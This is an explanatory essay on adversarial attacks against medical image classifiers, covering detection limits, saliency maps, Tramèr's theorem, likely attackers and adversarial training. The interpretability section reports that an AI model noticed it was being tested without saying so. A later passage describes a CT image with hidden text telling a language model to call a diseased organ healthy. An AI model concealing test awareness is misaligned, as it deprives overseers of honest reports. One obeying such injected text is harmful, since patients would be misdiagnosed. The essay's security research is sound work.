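Whether a detector can recognise the trace depends on where the attack moves the image's activations. A move of 6 units could take them to a region where there are no real images, or into the middle of genuine images with a different diagnosis. In the second case, a detector that reads only those activations could not tell the altered image from the genuine ones.

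Foote and colleagues traced this path for an image of breast tissue by marking its position on a two-dimensional map of late-layer features after each step of the attack. The image began among the tumour images, moved towards the non-tumour images and settled among other attacked images. This group lay closer to genuine non-tumour images than to tumour images. Foote and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack fools the network rather than just swamping it with noise. The clustering makes attacked images easier for a detector to learn, but their closeness to genuine non-tumour images makes the two harder to tell apart.

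### One tampered X-ray in both classifiers

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax. An attacker alters it by at most one brightness level per pixel, and the classifier answers "no finding". Assume that the attacker has managed this against both kinds of classifier, with a different perturbation for each. An auditor could then ask the following questions:

| Step | Feature-based classifier | Deep network |
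|---|---|---|
| Preparing the image | Does the outline cover the right region? | Does the resized image still look normal? |
| First measurements | Are the brightness, shape and texture values plausible? | Do the edge and brightness filters respond as usual? |
| Middle layers | No equivalent in most systems | Do the activations resemble those of clean images? |
| Last set of numbers | Are the selected features plausible together? | Are the activations close to those of clean images with this diagnosis? |
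| Decision | Which features or stored cases had most influence? | Which activations had most influence, and which training images are most similar? |
| Diagnosis | Does a radiologist agree? | Does a radiologist agree? |

The outline is the easiest thing to check. If a segmentation program drew it and the perturbation made the program leave out the trapped air, a radiologist could see the mistake at once. An ordinary diagnostic network has no outline, so a radiologist can't check it this way.

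The auditor may learn little from the first measurements in either system. The mean brightness of the lung can't have changed by more than one level. Local binary patterns may have changed a lot in the smooth, dark area of trapped air, but the auditor has no untampered copy to compare them with. An earlier X-ray of the same patient might help, though differences in posture or exposure could also change the texture.

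In ResNet-50, each filter in the first layer combines 147 pixel values. If its weights have an average size of 0.05 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of at most 1/255 per pixel can change the filter's output by at most 147 × 0.05 / 255, or about 0.03, which an auditor would probably not notice. The middle layers may show larger changes, but an auditor would not know what values to expect there and would have to compare them statistically with those from clean images.

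The last step before a deep network's answer is easier to inspect than the network's opacity suggests. Given an X-ray of a collapsed lung, an auditor could retrieve the training X-rays with the most similar late-layer activations and show them to a radiologist. If they all show healthy lungs, the network has evidently treated the collapsed lung as healthy. The same approach works for a nearest-neighbour classifier built on radiomic features. It would not distinguish an attack from an ordinary mistake in either case, because a classifier that misreads an unaltered X-ray would also place it among healthy lungs.

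So the feature-based system gives a person two extra checks, on the outline and on the familiar measurements. These checks would help most against an attack that makes the outline or a measurement visibly wrong, and least against one that slightly shifts many texture features.

### Are saliency maps good evidence of tampering?

A saliency map is meant to show which parts of an image most affected a network's decision, often by calculating how fast the score changes with each pixel. If an X-ray has been tampered with, an auditor would hope to see the highlighted area move away from the disease.

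In Foote and colleagues' examples, the maps emphasised tumour cells before the attack. The emphasis moved away from those cells when the attack made the network miss a tumour, and towards non-tumorous cells when it made the network detect a tumour that wasn't there. Ma and colleagues saw similar shifts.

These researchers could compare the maps from before and after the attack, but a hospital would have only the second map, and an odd-looking map can also come from an ordinary mistake. A sensible-looking map is not reassuring either, because Foote and colleagues' network had convincing maps on clean images and was still extremely easy to fool. They therefore warn that such maps do not show that a network relies on robust features.

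It is also unclear how well the maps describe the network. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) set out several ways to test this on chest X-rays with pneumonia. One test measures how much the highlighted area overlaps with boxes drawn around the disease. Another replaces the network's learned parameters with random ones. If the map hardly changes, it can't have been showing what the trained network had learned. A third compares maps from separately trained networks.

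In a larger evaluation, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Jayashree Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital found that all eight saliency methods they tested failed at least one criterion. Five failed the test with random parameters on one set of images, and two failed it on the other. Most also gave less consistent results across repeated training than networks trained specifically to locate abnormalities. The researchers recommend using those networks instead when the aim is to locate disease.

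This makes saliency maps poor evidence for a person trying to understand a suspicious diagnosis. An automatic detector can still use them, because it can exploit a consistent change in the maps even if they misrepresent how the network reached its diagnosis. The best of Watson and Al Moubayed's detectors, which used similar maps made from SHAP values, were almost perfect against attacks they had trained on.

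Feature-based methods can also produce maps. If software calculates a texture feature at every point, the map shows exactly what the formula measures, and there are no learned parameters to randomise. But the map shows only where the feature's value is high or low. How much those values affected the diagnosis depends on the classifier that uses them.

### Interpretability research in 2026

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network's activations represent and how they produce its answers. If they could do this reliably, much of the argument from opacity would disappear. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the best known in the field, announced that it was giving more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It had previously aimed mainly at a full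 understanding of a network's mechanisms. One reason for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so people who read only the written output may miss problems. This makes it more urgent to develop monitors that read activations directly.

Researchers have also tried to translate activations into text. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method, one language model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The descriptions become more informative during training, but it does not directly require them to be faithful. Anthropic used the method to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

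*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change a year earlier, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical goals. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, team member Neel Nanda gives the example of researchers who wanted to stop a language model from recognising that they were testing it. Trying to understand the model almost completely had not helped, but simply subtracting activations seemed to work.

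All this research is on language models, which perform far more varied tasks than a classifier that chooses between two diagnoses. It is therefore only weak evidence that nobody could understand a diagnostic ResNet-50.

The most relevant recent work on images gives more reason for optimism. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits InceptionV1, a classifier of everyday images. Researchers had found almost no interpretable units in its last layer, and many blamed superposition, the overlap between features that Gorton and Lewis hold responsible for adversarial examples. Cammarata improved the network's design without changing its size or training data, and judged 99% to 100% of the units in that layer easy to interpret. The network stayed broadly understandable across versions that differed 300-fold in size.

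Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and his employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability tools. The result would need testing on a network trained for diagnosis. Even if it held there, we could know what a unit normally responds to without knowing how it responds under attack. A unit that usually responds to the edge of a lung might also respond to a faint pattern that no person would call an edge.

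Two studies of language models support part of Cammarata's view. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, reports that units are predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many units, but those units generally represented related concepts. A concept can therefore involve many units and still be readable.

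Even if each unit in a deep network were readable, reading them all would be a lot of work. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units 23 language models needed to keep their predictions almost unchanged on each piece of text. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of units rose about twentyfold. If diagnostic networks behave similarly, a larger one could be harder to audit even if its units were equally readable.

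### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

One obstacle to detection is mathematical, and better interpretability would not remove it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector that withstands every attack of a given size can be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack of half that size. Researchers have found robust classifiers very hard to build, so robust detectors should be hard too.

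In Tramèr's theorem, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust on an untouched image at distance ε if it diagnoses that image correctly and, for every image within ε of it, either gives the same diagnosis or rejects the image. If a detector fails this condition for a share β of images, then one can build a classifier with no option to reject that is robust at distance ε/2 on all but at most a share β of images.

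Given a possibly tampered image x̂, the new classifier first runs the detector. If the detector gives a diagnosis, the classifier returns it. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's diagnosis for that image. If it finds none, it guesses.

To see why this works, take an image x on which the detector is robust, and let an attacker move it by at most ε/2, to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its diagnosis is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search is certain to find an acceptable image, since x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search might find a different image x′ first, but x′ can't be too far from x:

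d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector never accepts a wrongly diagnosed image within ε of x. It accepts x′, so its diagnosis of x′ must be y, and the new classifier is right. By the same logic, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The word "nearly" in the title refers to both the halved distance and the amount of computation the search needs. If each of 150,528 pixel values can change by at most one level in either direction, the number of images to search has more than 71,000 digits, so nobody could use this classifier in a hospital. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because the construction needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classification more than a lack of computing power does.

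The theorem's converse is that one can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any image within ε/2 of another image that the classifier diagnoses differently. Searching for such an image is again impractical in general, and the detector may reject some untouched images.

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed at the time. Those 12 included three methods that researchers have also tried on medical images. The results for Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector implied at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs under any attack of up to 10/255, while the best existing classifier reached 59%. For local intrinsic dimensionality on handwritten digits, the figures were 99% and 72%. For Feinman and colleagues' detector on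 CIFAR-10, the gap was smaller, at 43% and 36%.

Tramèr thinks these researchers' detectors would probably fail against stronger attacks, since the researchers had tested most of them against only a fixed set of attacks, and others had already broken several. The only other possibility is that these researchers had made a breakthrough in classification without realizing it.

The theorem doesn't rule out good detectors for medical images, particularly against very small perturbations. Tramèr uses a simple lower bound on how often a detector and classifier succeed together:

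success ≥ 1 − false alarms − missed attacks − the classifier's ordinary errors

If a detector wrongly flags 7% of clean images and misses 7% of attacks, and its classifier is wrong 9% of the time, the two together succeed on at least 77% of images. If that held for every attack of up to 1/255, it would imply that a classifier exists that is right on 77% of images under any attack of up to half a brightness level. This would be a strong result, but not obviously impossible. Mouton and colleagues' adversarially trained network for small retinal scans kept a balanced accuracy of 59% under attacks eight times as large.

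The proof is not specific to deep networks. It treats the detector as a function that takes in an image and returns an answer, so it applies equally to a random forest using radiomic features. It also holds whether the detector uses pixels, outputs or activations, and even if the network is perfectly transparent. The theorem does need a true measure of distance, which excludes the usual way of measuring adversarial patches by the area they cover.

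The theorem suggests one way the kind of classifier could matter. If classifiers built on hand-designed features turned out to be more robust on some diagnostic task, the converse would mean that, at least in principle, they could be used to build a better detector. The advantage would come from their resistance to attacks, not from being easier to interpret.

### Measuring detection in both kinds of classifier

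None of the studies discussed so far measures how well detectors catch the same attacks in both kinds of classifier. Hsain and colleagues came closest. They attacked both kinds but did not try to detect the attacks.

A direct test could train two otherwise identical support vector machines on the same patients, one using radiomic features and the other using a deep network's late activations. Researchers would attack each with perturbations designed for it, under the same perturbation budget, and apply the same Mahalanobis detector to the features or activations it receives. They would then compare the share of successful attacks caught at the same false-alarm rate. To test more directly whether opacity makes inspection harder, they could also compare how well radiologists pick out tampered cases from the named features and from unlabelled activations.

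## Who could attack a clinical classifier, and has it happened?

The need for detection depends on who would want to tamper with a medical image and whether they could access it. Finlayson and colleagues focused on people inside the healthcare system, who already handle the images and could make money from a false result. The US spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate of medical fraud in 2011 was as high as $272 billion.

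### What each attacker would gain

A dermatologist who earns a fee for each procedure makes more money by removing more moles. Finlayson and colleagues cite one in Florida who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. To prevent unnecessary removals, an insurer could run every photograph through a melanoma classifier before paying. A dishonest dermatologist could then perturb photographs of harmless moles so that the classifier calls them malignant. This requires no break-in, because the dermatologist takes and submits the photographs. But the insurer controls the classifier, so the attack would usually be black-box.

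Milder ways of gaming insurers are already common. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, describe "upcoding", in which a doctor bills for a more expensive service than the one provided. They also describe advice on the Endocrine Society's website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers tend to reject that combination. The advice is to list the diseases that make up the syndrome instead. With images, a doctor could send the most favourable of several photographs or choose a helpful camera angle. Finlayson expects many doctors to be more comfortable with this than with sending fakes (*FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, a 2019 blog post). Such a photograph contains no computed perturbation for a detector to find.

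An insurer would gain from the opposite error. Suppose government rules oblige it to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier confirms diabetic retinopathy. The insurer could perturb photographs of mild cases so that the classifier misses the disease, and avoid paying for some operations. It would have to alter the photographs before they reached the classifier. If the insurer ran the classifier, it would have white-box access, but it could then raise the threshold for a positive result instead. That would be simpler, though perhaps easier for an auditor to find.

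A company testing a cancer drug has more at stake. Finlayson and colleagues cite a median revenue of $1.67 billion per cancer drug within four years of approval. If the regulator let a deep network measure the tumours, the company could perturb the scans taken after treatment so that the tumours seemed to have shrunk. It already collects the scans, and could even publish the perturbed ones without anyone seeing the change. Blinding would make the attack harder, because the people who handle the scans wouldn't know which patients received the drug. If they perturbed everyone's later scans, the control group would seem to improve too, and the drug would show no advantage. The attack would be easier in a trial without a control group.

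Some attackers might mean well. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid and adds particular phrases or billing codes to the record to get past an algorithm that would otherwise deny it. A doctor could perturb a scan for the same reason.

A saboteur trying to hurt patients or discredit a hospital would need to break into the systems that store or forward images, or get help from an employee. Finlayson thinks this is possible but not particularly likely. By 2019, people had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, but few seemed motivated to do it.

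Extortion is a more familiar crime in hospitals. In AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, Renato Cuocolo of the University of Salerno describes a future attacker who mixes a small share of fake data into a hospital's records and demands payment for a list of what is genuine. The attacker would need write access to the archive. Cuocolo has in mind images made by generative models. Perturbed images would give an extortionist less leverage, since doctors could still read them correctly. But a hospital that can't check its images might have to take even an empty threat seriously.

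### Is medicine unusually exposed?

Finlayson and colleagues also argued that medicine has technical weaknesses that many other fields lack. One is that medical images are highly standardised, with set positions and exposures, so a perturbation doesn't have to work across changes of angle or light, as it would on a road sign in front of a self-driving car. This matters mainly for attacks made before the camera captures the image, because someone who alters the digital file afterwards avoids these changes in any field.

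Medical images also vary more than the argument implies. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, list changes in imaging hardware among the reasons a classifier's performance can decline over time. The standardisation that does exist may also help defenders, because they can specify more precisely what an unaltered image looks like. Finlayson and colleagues themselves considered defences designed for medical images promising for this reason.

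The point about shared pretrained networks has stronger experimental support. In some of the tests by Bortsova and colleagues, shared pretraining made attacks transfer much better. They advise manufacturers not to rely only on standard pretrained networks and public image collections, and to keep design details private. Feature-based classifiers don't share a pretrained network, but an attacker can get some similar help from the published formulas for radiomic features.

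Attackers can exploit ambiguous diagnoses. If they perturb only borderline images, a human reviewer who disagrees with the classifier can't be sure that it was wrong. Nash and colleagues report that even a "normal" chest X-ray has no standard definition. One study counted an X-ray as normal only if it showed no chronic changes or anatomical variations, and labelled X-rays with minor findings "unremarkable".

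The ambiguity helps an attacker hide an attack on one case, but it helps much less over many cases. Suppose a classifier normally calls half of all borderline moles malignant. If the cases are independent, the chance that it calls 20 in a row from one clinic malignant is about one in a million. An insurer could notice this by comparing clinics, without examining the images, although an innocent cause, such as an unusual camera, might produce the same pattern.

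The last weakness is that hospitals update software slowly. Finlayson and colleagues cite the coding system for diseases. In 2013 most US hospitals still used the 1978 edition, although its replacement had appeared in 1990, and switching could cost a large centre $20 million. Classifiers may be easier to update than this suggests. In December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on change control plans, which let a manufacturer agree on future changes to an algorithm with the agency in advance. AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software* reports one such plan for a product that marks findings on chest X-rays.

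Faster updates would help only if there were a good fix to install, and published medical defences have failed against attackers who knew about them. The systems around the classifier are also old. Bortsova and colleagues point out that the standard format for storing and sending medical images dates from before cybersecurity was a concern.

### Why not just swap the scan?

An intruder who can overwrite images in a hospital's archive can often use simpler methods that require no knowledge of gradients, such as editing the written report or replacing the original scan with another patient's. Either would mislead doctors as well as the classifier. A dishonest dermatologist could likewise photograph one real melanoma and submit the picture for many patients.

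Finlayson and colleagues reply that a swapped image can be detected, because X-rays, retinal photographs and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. Software could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search past submissions for the same image under another name. A perturbed image of the right patient would pass both checks, because the perturbation leaves the patient's anatomy unchanged. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues therefore expect an arms race in which fraudsters first submit photographs of other people's moles, then turn to perturbations once insurers start checking identities.

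The reply depends on insurers and hospitals running such checks, and a new patient has no earlier images to compare. It also doesn't address forgeries that alter only part of an image. The *CT-GAN* forgeries, which also fooled radiologists, left most of each patient's anatomy in place, so they might pass an identity check.

Bortsova and colleagues thought perturbations were a more likely threat than forged images, partly because realistic forgeries were hard to make and control. That reason is weaker now that general-purpose models can draw chest X-rays that radiologists often accept as real. A perturbation still has the advantage of adding no false anatomy for a later reviewer to find. In a borderline case, the reviewer would see a genuine image and a defensible diagnosis.

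Sceptics can also point out that a perturbation achieves little if a doctor reads the image and makes up their own mind. The perturbation could still matter if the doctor defers to the classifier, or if the classifier decides which images the doctor reads first.

Black-box attacks are also much less reliable than white-box attacks, which make classifiers fail almost completely in tests. How much this matters depends on the attacker's motive. A dermatologist whose perturbations worked half the time would still profit if a refused claim cost nothing, whereas a drug company would risk a whole trial. Feedback would help an attacker improve, but Finlayson reports that most clinicians he spoke to received no formal explanation when insurers refused their claims.

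Finlayson himself agrees with much of the sceptical case. In 2019 he knew of no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers for approvals, and he called attacks on imaging systems explicitly hypothetical. He answered "Nowhere close!" to the question of whether adversarial attacks were the biggest concern about machine learning in healthcare. He worried more about classifiers that fail on new patient populations, discriminatory bias and overdiagnosis. He raised the subject because decision-makers at hospitals and insurers, who were investing heavily in the technology, generally hadn't heard of adversarial examples.

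### The record up to December 2026

In March 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in healthcare. There still appears to be no publicly confirmed attack of this kind on a clinical classifier.

One unconfirmed claim of an attack comes from AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, an unsigned article about an unnamed National Health Service (NHS) trust in the east of England. It alleges that someone added the same perturbation, of at most 4/255, to between 340 and 400 chest X-rays over about six weeks to make an AI system miss disease. The article says the trust confirmed the attack in May 2026, but no NHS body, regulator or established news organisation seems to have done so.

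The details are also hard to reconcile. According to the article, the perturbation was designed to produce confident negative answers, yet the manufacturer noticed it because too many scores fell in the middle of the range. A perturbation that only partly worked could produce such scores. But without a named trust, manufacturer or document, the article is not good evidence that any attack took place.

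Researchers have demonstrated many attacks, and news coverage sometimes blurs the difference between these demonstrations and real attacks. Behrends, in *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection*, describes "real-world cases" that speakers presented at a 2026 radiology congress in Vienna. One is a CT image with hidden text instructing a language model to ignore the disease and call the organ healthy, but the article credits its CT illustration to a 2025 research paper. This attack also relies on the meaning of the words, which an adversarial perturbation doesn't need to do. *No Evidence of Disease*, a 2026 research paper, studies perturbations that make report-writing models produce clinically dangerous accounts of chest CT scans.

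Ordinary cyberattacks on healthcare, by contrast, are frequent. Behrends describes a phishing email that left a county's health service working with pen and paper for months. In 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, which provides pathology services in London. According to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident*, they published stolen data that June, and restoring services fully took until December. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) describes radiology departments as particularly vulnerable.

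Outsiders can sometimes view medical images without breaking in. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images openly accessible on over 2,000 servers in 67 countries. In November 2026, Yesil reported in *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* that widely used image-archive software had been recalled over a security flaw. The recall doesn't show that anyone had exploited the flaw, and people who can view an image can't necessarily change it. Still, these cases make it hard to argue that outsiders could never reach a hospital's images.

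The lack of confirmed attacks on classifiers is only modest evidence that none has happened, because a successful one would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis unless someone ran a detector or compared the image with an untouched copy. But criminals have had access to hospital systems for years, and they can make money by locking or stealing data without having to fool a classifier.

### How many systems act without a doctor?

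Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* defines autonomous reporting as an AI system producing the final report with no doctor involved. An attack on such a system could do more harm than an attack on one whose answers a doctor checks. There seems to be no published count of how many autonomous systems are in use.

The nearest figure is for all medical AI. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 FDA authorisations up to June 2026, 1,230 of them in radiology. The FDA's list doesn't record whether a doctor checks a product's answers or whether any hospital uses it. The list also includes 399 entries for scanners and other imaging equipment with built-in AI, many of which may not diagnose anything.

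The clearest autonomous examples in the US screen for diabetic retinopathy. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* names IDx-DR, the system behind the FDA's April 2018 decision, and EyeArt, which followed in 2020. The FDA's panel for eye devices led the review of only ten entries on the list, so there are probably few products of this kind, but IDx-DR alone is in over 1,000 clinics, according to its manufacturer. It decides whether to refer a patient to a specialist and does not make a final diagnosis.

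In the European Union, Oxipit's ChestLink is certified to analyze chest X-rays autonomously. It takes an X-ray off the radiologists' worklist when it classifies the image as normal with high confidence, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*. Nash and colleagues explain that the same use is illegal in the UK, where a human must sign the final report. Some newer products also keep a doctor in charge, such as the system described in AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*, which drafts a report for a radiologist to approve.

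With the autonomous systems, the most dangerous attack would hide disease. IDx-DR detected 87.2% of cases in its main trial, missing about one in eight without any attack. If someone perturbed a patient's photograph to hide disease the system would otherwise have caught, the patient would go home without a referral, and the mistake might go unnoticed until the next screening.

Autonomous chest X-ray systems use stricter thresholds. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which such systems caught more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but cleared only 28% to 67% of normal ones. Stricter thresholds make ordinary misses rare, but they might not stop a white-box attack, which can make a classifier give a wrong answer with almost complete confidence.

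Taking radiologists out also removes the usual way of finding errors, which is to compare their reports with the system's. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that the system called normal. If they re-read 5%, and an attacker had altered 20 of those X-rays, there would be a 64% chance that the selection included at least one altered X-ray, but the radiologist would probably take it for an ordinary error by the system.

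Protection against billing fraud depends on whether anyone at the insurer looks at the image before the company pays. A doctor at the clinic cannot be relied on to catch the fraud, because that doctor may be the attacker.

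## What protects a clinical classifier when detection is unreliable?

A hospital that can't count on spotting tampered images can try to make the tampering fail, or stop it from reaching the classifier. The most widely studied way to make it fail is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that keep the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep it small after an attacker has done the worst the budget allows:

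minimise over θ: E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the training images. Mądry and colleagues stated the problem in this min-max form. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which the training program solves approximately by running PGD on each image. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images. With ten steps of PGD, each training step takes roughly eleven times the usual computation.

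For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact answer. The worst perturbation lowers a diseased patient's score s by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the classifier trains on

s − ε · Σ_i |w_i|

In the earlier example with 150,528 small weights, an attack that changes each pixel value by at most one brightness level can turn a score of 3 into −2.9. Training can raise the score under attack by shrinking the many small weights, so that the classifier relies on fewer, stronger signs of disease. We should then expect lower accuracy on clean images, because the classifier no longer uses faint evidence that may have helped there.

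The attacked images used in training also have to be recomputed as the network changes. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* reports no gain from repeatedly retraining the network on stored examples computed against its previous version, but computing new examples throughout training worked.

### Clean and attacked accuracy

On ImageNet, a dataset of everyday photographs, the robust networks compared in *VanillaBench* (2026) are clearly less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same design. They classify 50% to 84% of clean images correctly and 26% to 64% of images attacked with a budget of 4/255.

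Mouton and colleagues found a smaller drop in clean accuracy on their five sets of small medical images. Adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points, and raised it under attack from about zero to between 57% and 74%. They used a variant called TRADES, which minimises the ordinary loss on the clean image plus five times a measure of how far the network's probabilities move when PGD alters the image. A larger multiplier would favour robustness over clean accuracy. They trained on ten-step PGD but tested with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, so the resistance extended beyond the attack used in training.

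Adversarial training helps less evenly in cancer classifiers for CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI. These classifiers were right on 75.4%, 76.4% and 93.6% of unaltered images, respectively. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that a perturbation of 0.004, about one brightness level, cut these figures to 25.6%, 23.9% and 6.4%. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked images by up to 42.9, 35.7 and 73.2 percentage points, with smaller gains against larger perturbations.

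The detector study by Joel and colleagues, which used the same three kinds of scan, gives a rough idea of how much accuracy on clean scans is lost through adversarial training. Their adversarially trained classifier scored 75.8% on an equal mixture of clean and attacked CT scans, slightly more than the ordinary one scored on clean scans alone. If it did no better on attacked scans than on clean ones, it lost no accuracy on clean CT scans. Under the same assumption, the loss was at most about ten points on mammograms and five on MRI.

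The benefit may also depend on the network. Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, trained five designs to tell benign from malignant skin lesions. The perturbations had a budget of 2/255 in training and 4/255 in testing. One test used an improved PGD that adjusts its own step size. The accuracies were:

| Network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | FGSM, adversarial training | PGD, adversarial training | Improved PGD, adversarial training |
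|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 87.7% | 82.3% | 81.2% | 78.6% | 73.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.6% | 70.2% | 85.6% | 64.7% | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 88.9% | 60.2% | 82.7% | 66.2% | 27.9% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0% | 46.5% | 80.8% | 46.1% | 7.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.2% | 70.2% | 66.4% | 19.9% | 0.2% |

I would not trust every column.

Three of the adversarially trained networks scored far higher under FGSM than on clean images, EfficientNet-B2 by 34 points. An attack shouldn't improve a classifier, so the clean figures for these three are probably wrong, perhaps because the software processed clean and attacked images differently. The two PGD columns, which have the same budget, are more informative. ResNet-50's accuracy was 66.2% under ordinary PGD but 27.9% under the version with the better search, which reduced MobileNetV2's accuracy to almost zero. Anyone who had tested only with ordinary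 PGD would have greatly overestimated the protection.

ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, did well throughout and lost only about five points on clean images. Neethunath and colleagues credit its design, but they trained each network only once.

### Can the cost disappear?

Han and colleagues report adversarial training with no significant loss of clean accuracy. They changed batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's activations using their average and spread. Attacked images produce different averages and spreads from clean ones, so Han and colleagues gave the network two sets of normalisation parameters, one for each kind of image, and let the two kinds share all the other parameters. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

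L(clean image, first set) + max over allowed δ of L(attacked image, second set)

One study tested ResNet-50 networks on 6,691 image patches from lung CT, 3,081 slices of knee MRI and 191,027 chest X-rays, with a perturbation limit of 0.005, or just over one brightness level, during adversarial training. With a single set of normalisation parameters, adversarial training lowered the AUC significantly on the CT and MRI images, and by less on the much larger X-ray collection. With two sets, the AUC did not differ significantly from ordinary training on any of the three datasets. It was also close to ordinary training on 22,433 X-rays from another institution, though slightly lower for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partly collapsed lungs.

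However, a hospital has to choose a set of parameters before it knows whether an image is clean. The first set gives good accuracy on clean images, but it may lack much of the second set's resistance to attacks, because Han and colleagues found that the loss around an image changes dramatically when they switch from one set to the other. Always using the second set would presumably bring back the loss of accuracy. Choosing correctly for each image would require a detector, which adversarial training was meant to make unnecessary.

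The CT phantom study also reports that adversarial training made the network more robust with no significant loss on clean scans, as scored by a combined measure of rating and localisation. The Carlini–Wagner attack changed 52.3% of the network's confidence ratings before the training and 7.3% afterwards, or 12.5% when the training also covered attacks on the cylinder's position. The training used simpler gradient-based examples, so the robustness extended to an attack that the network had not been trained on.

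The 7.3% probably understates how many scans remained vulnerable. After the training, FGSM almost never succeeded with an ε of 0.01 or less, but it still succeeded about 60% of the time near 0.1. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works and has no fixed upper limit, so a thorough search should have succeeded at least as often as FGSM. The Carlini–Wagner attack had also failed on nearly half the scans before there was any defence. The FGSM results are better evidence that the training helped against small perturbations, although a multi-step attack with a fixed limit on perturbation size would have been a harder test.

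Min-max training prepares a network only for the perturbations allowed in its inner maximization. That set excludes adversarial patches and images redrawn by a generative model.

### A guarantee from noisy copies

A classifier that has survived many attacks may still fail against a better one. Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The hospital's software makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common diagnosis. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves the strongest guarantee that this method can give with Gaussian noise.

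Suppose that the classifier gives the most common diagnosis to a noisy copy with probability at least p_A, and any other diagnosis with probability at most p_B. The result of the vote then can't change under any perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The length of a perturbation here is √(Σ_i δ_i²), where δ_i is the change to pixel i. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so it is 0 for 0.5 and 1.28 for 0.9. With only two diagnoses, the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

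The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the attacked image. If the attack moves the image only a short distance compared with σ, the clouds overlap heavily and most of the votes stay the same. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. For that classifier, the share of votes for the original diagnosis falls from p_A to

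Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖ / σ )

where ‖δ‖ is the perturbation's length. This stays above one half, and so wins a two-way vote, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R.

If an X-ray has pixel values from 0 to 1, the added noise has a σ of 0.25, and the classifier finds pneumothorax in 90% of the noisy copies, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. At worst, a perturbation of length 0.2 could lower the share of votes for pneumothorax to 68%, and one of length 0.32 could lower it to 50%.

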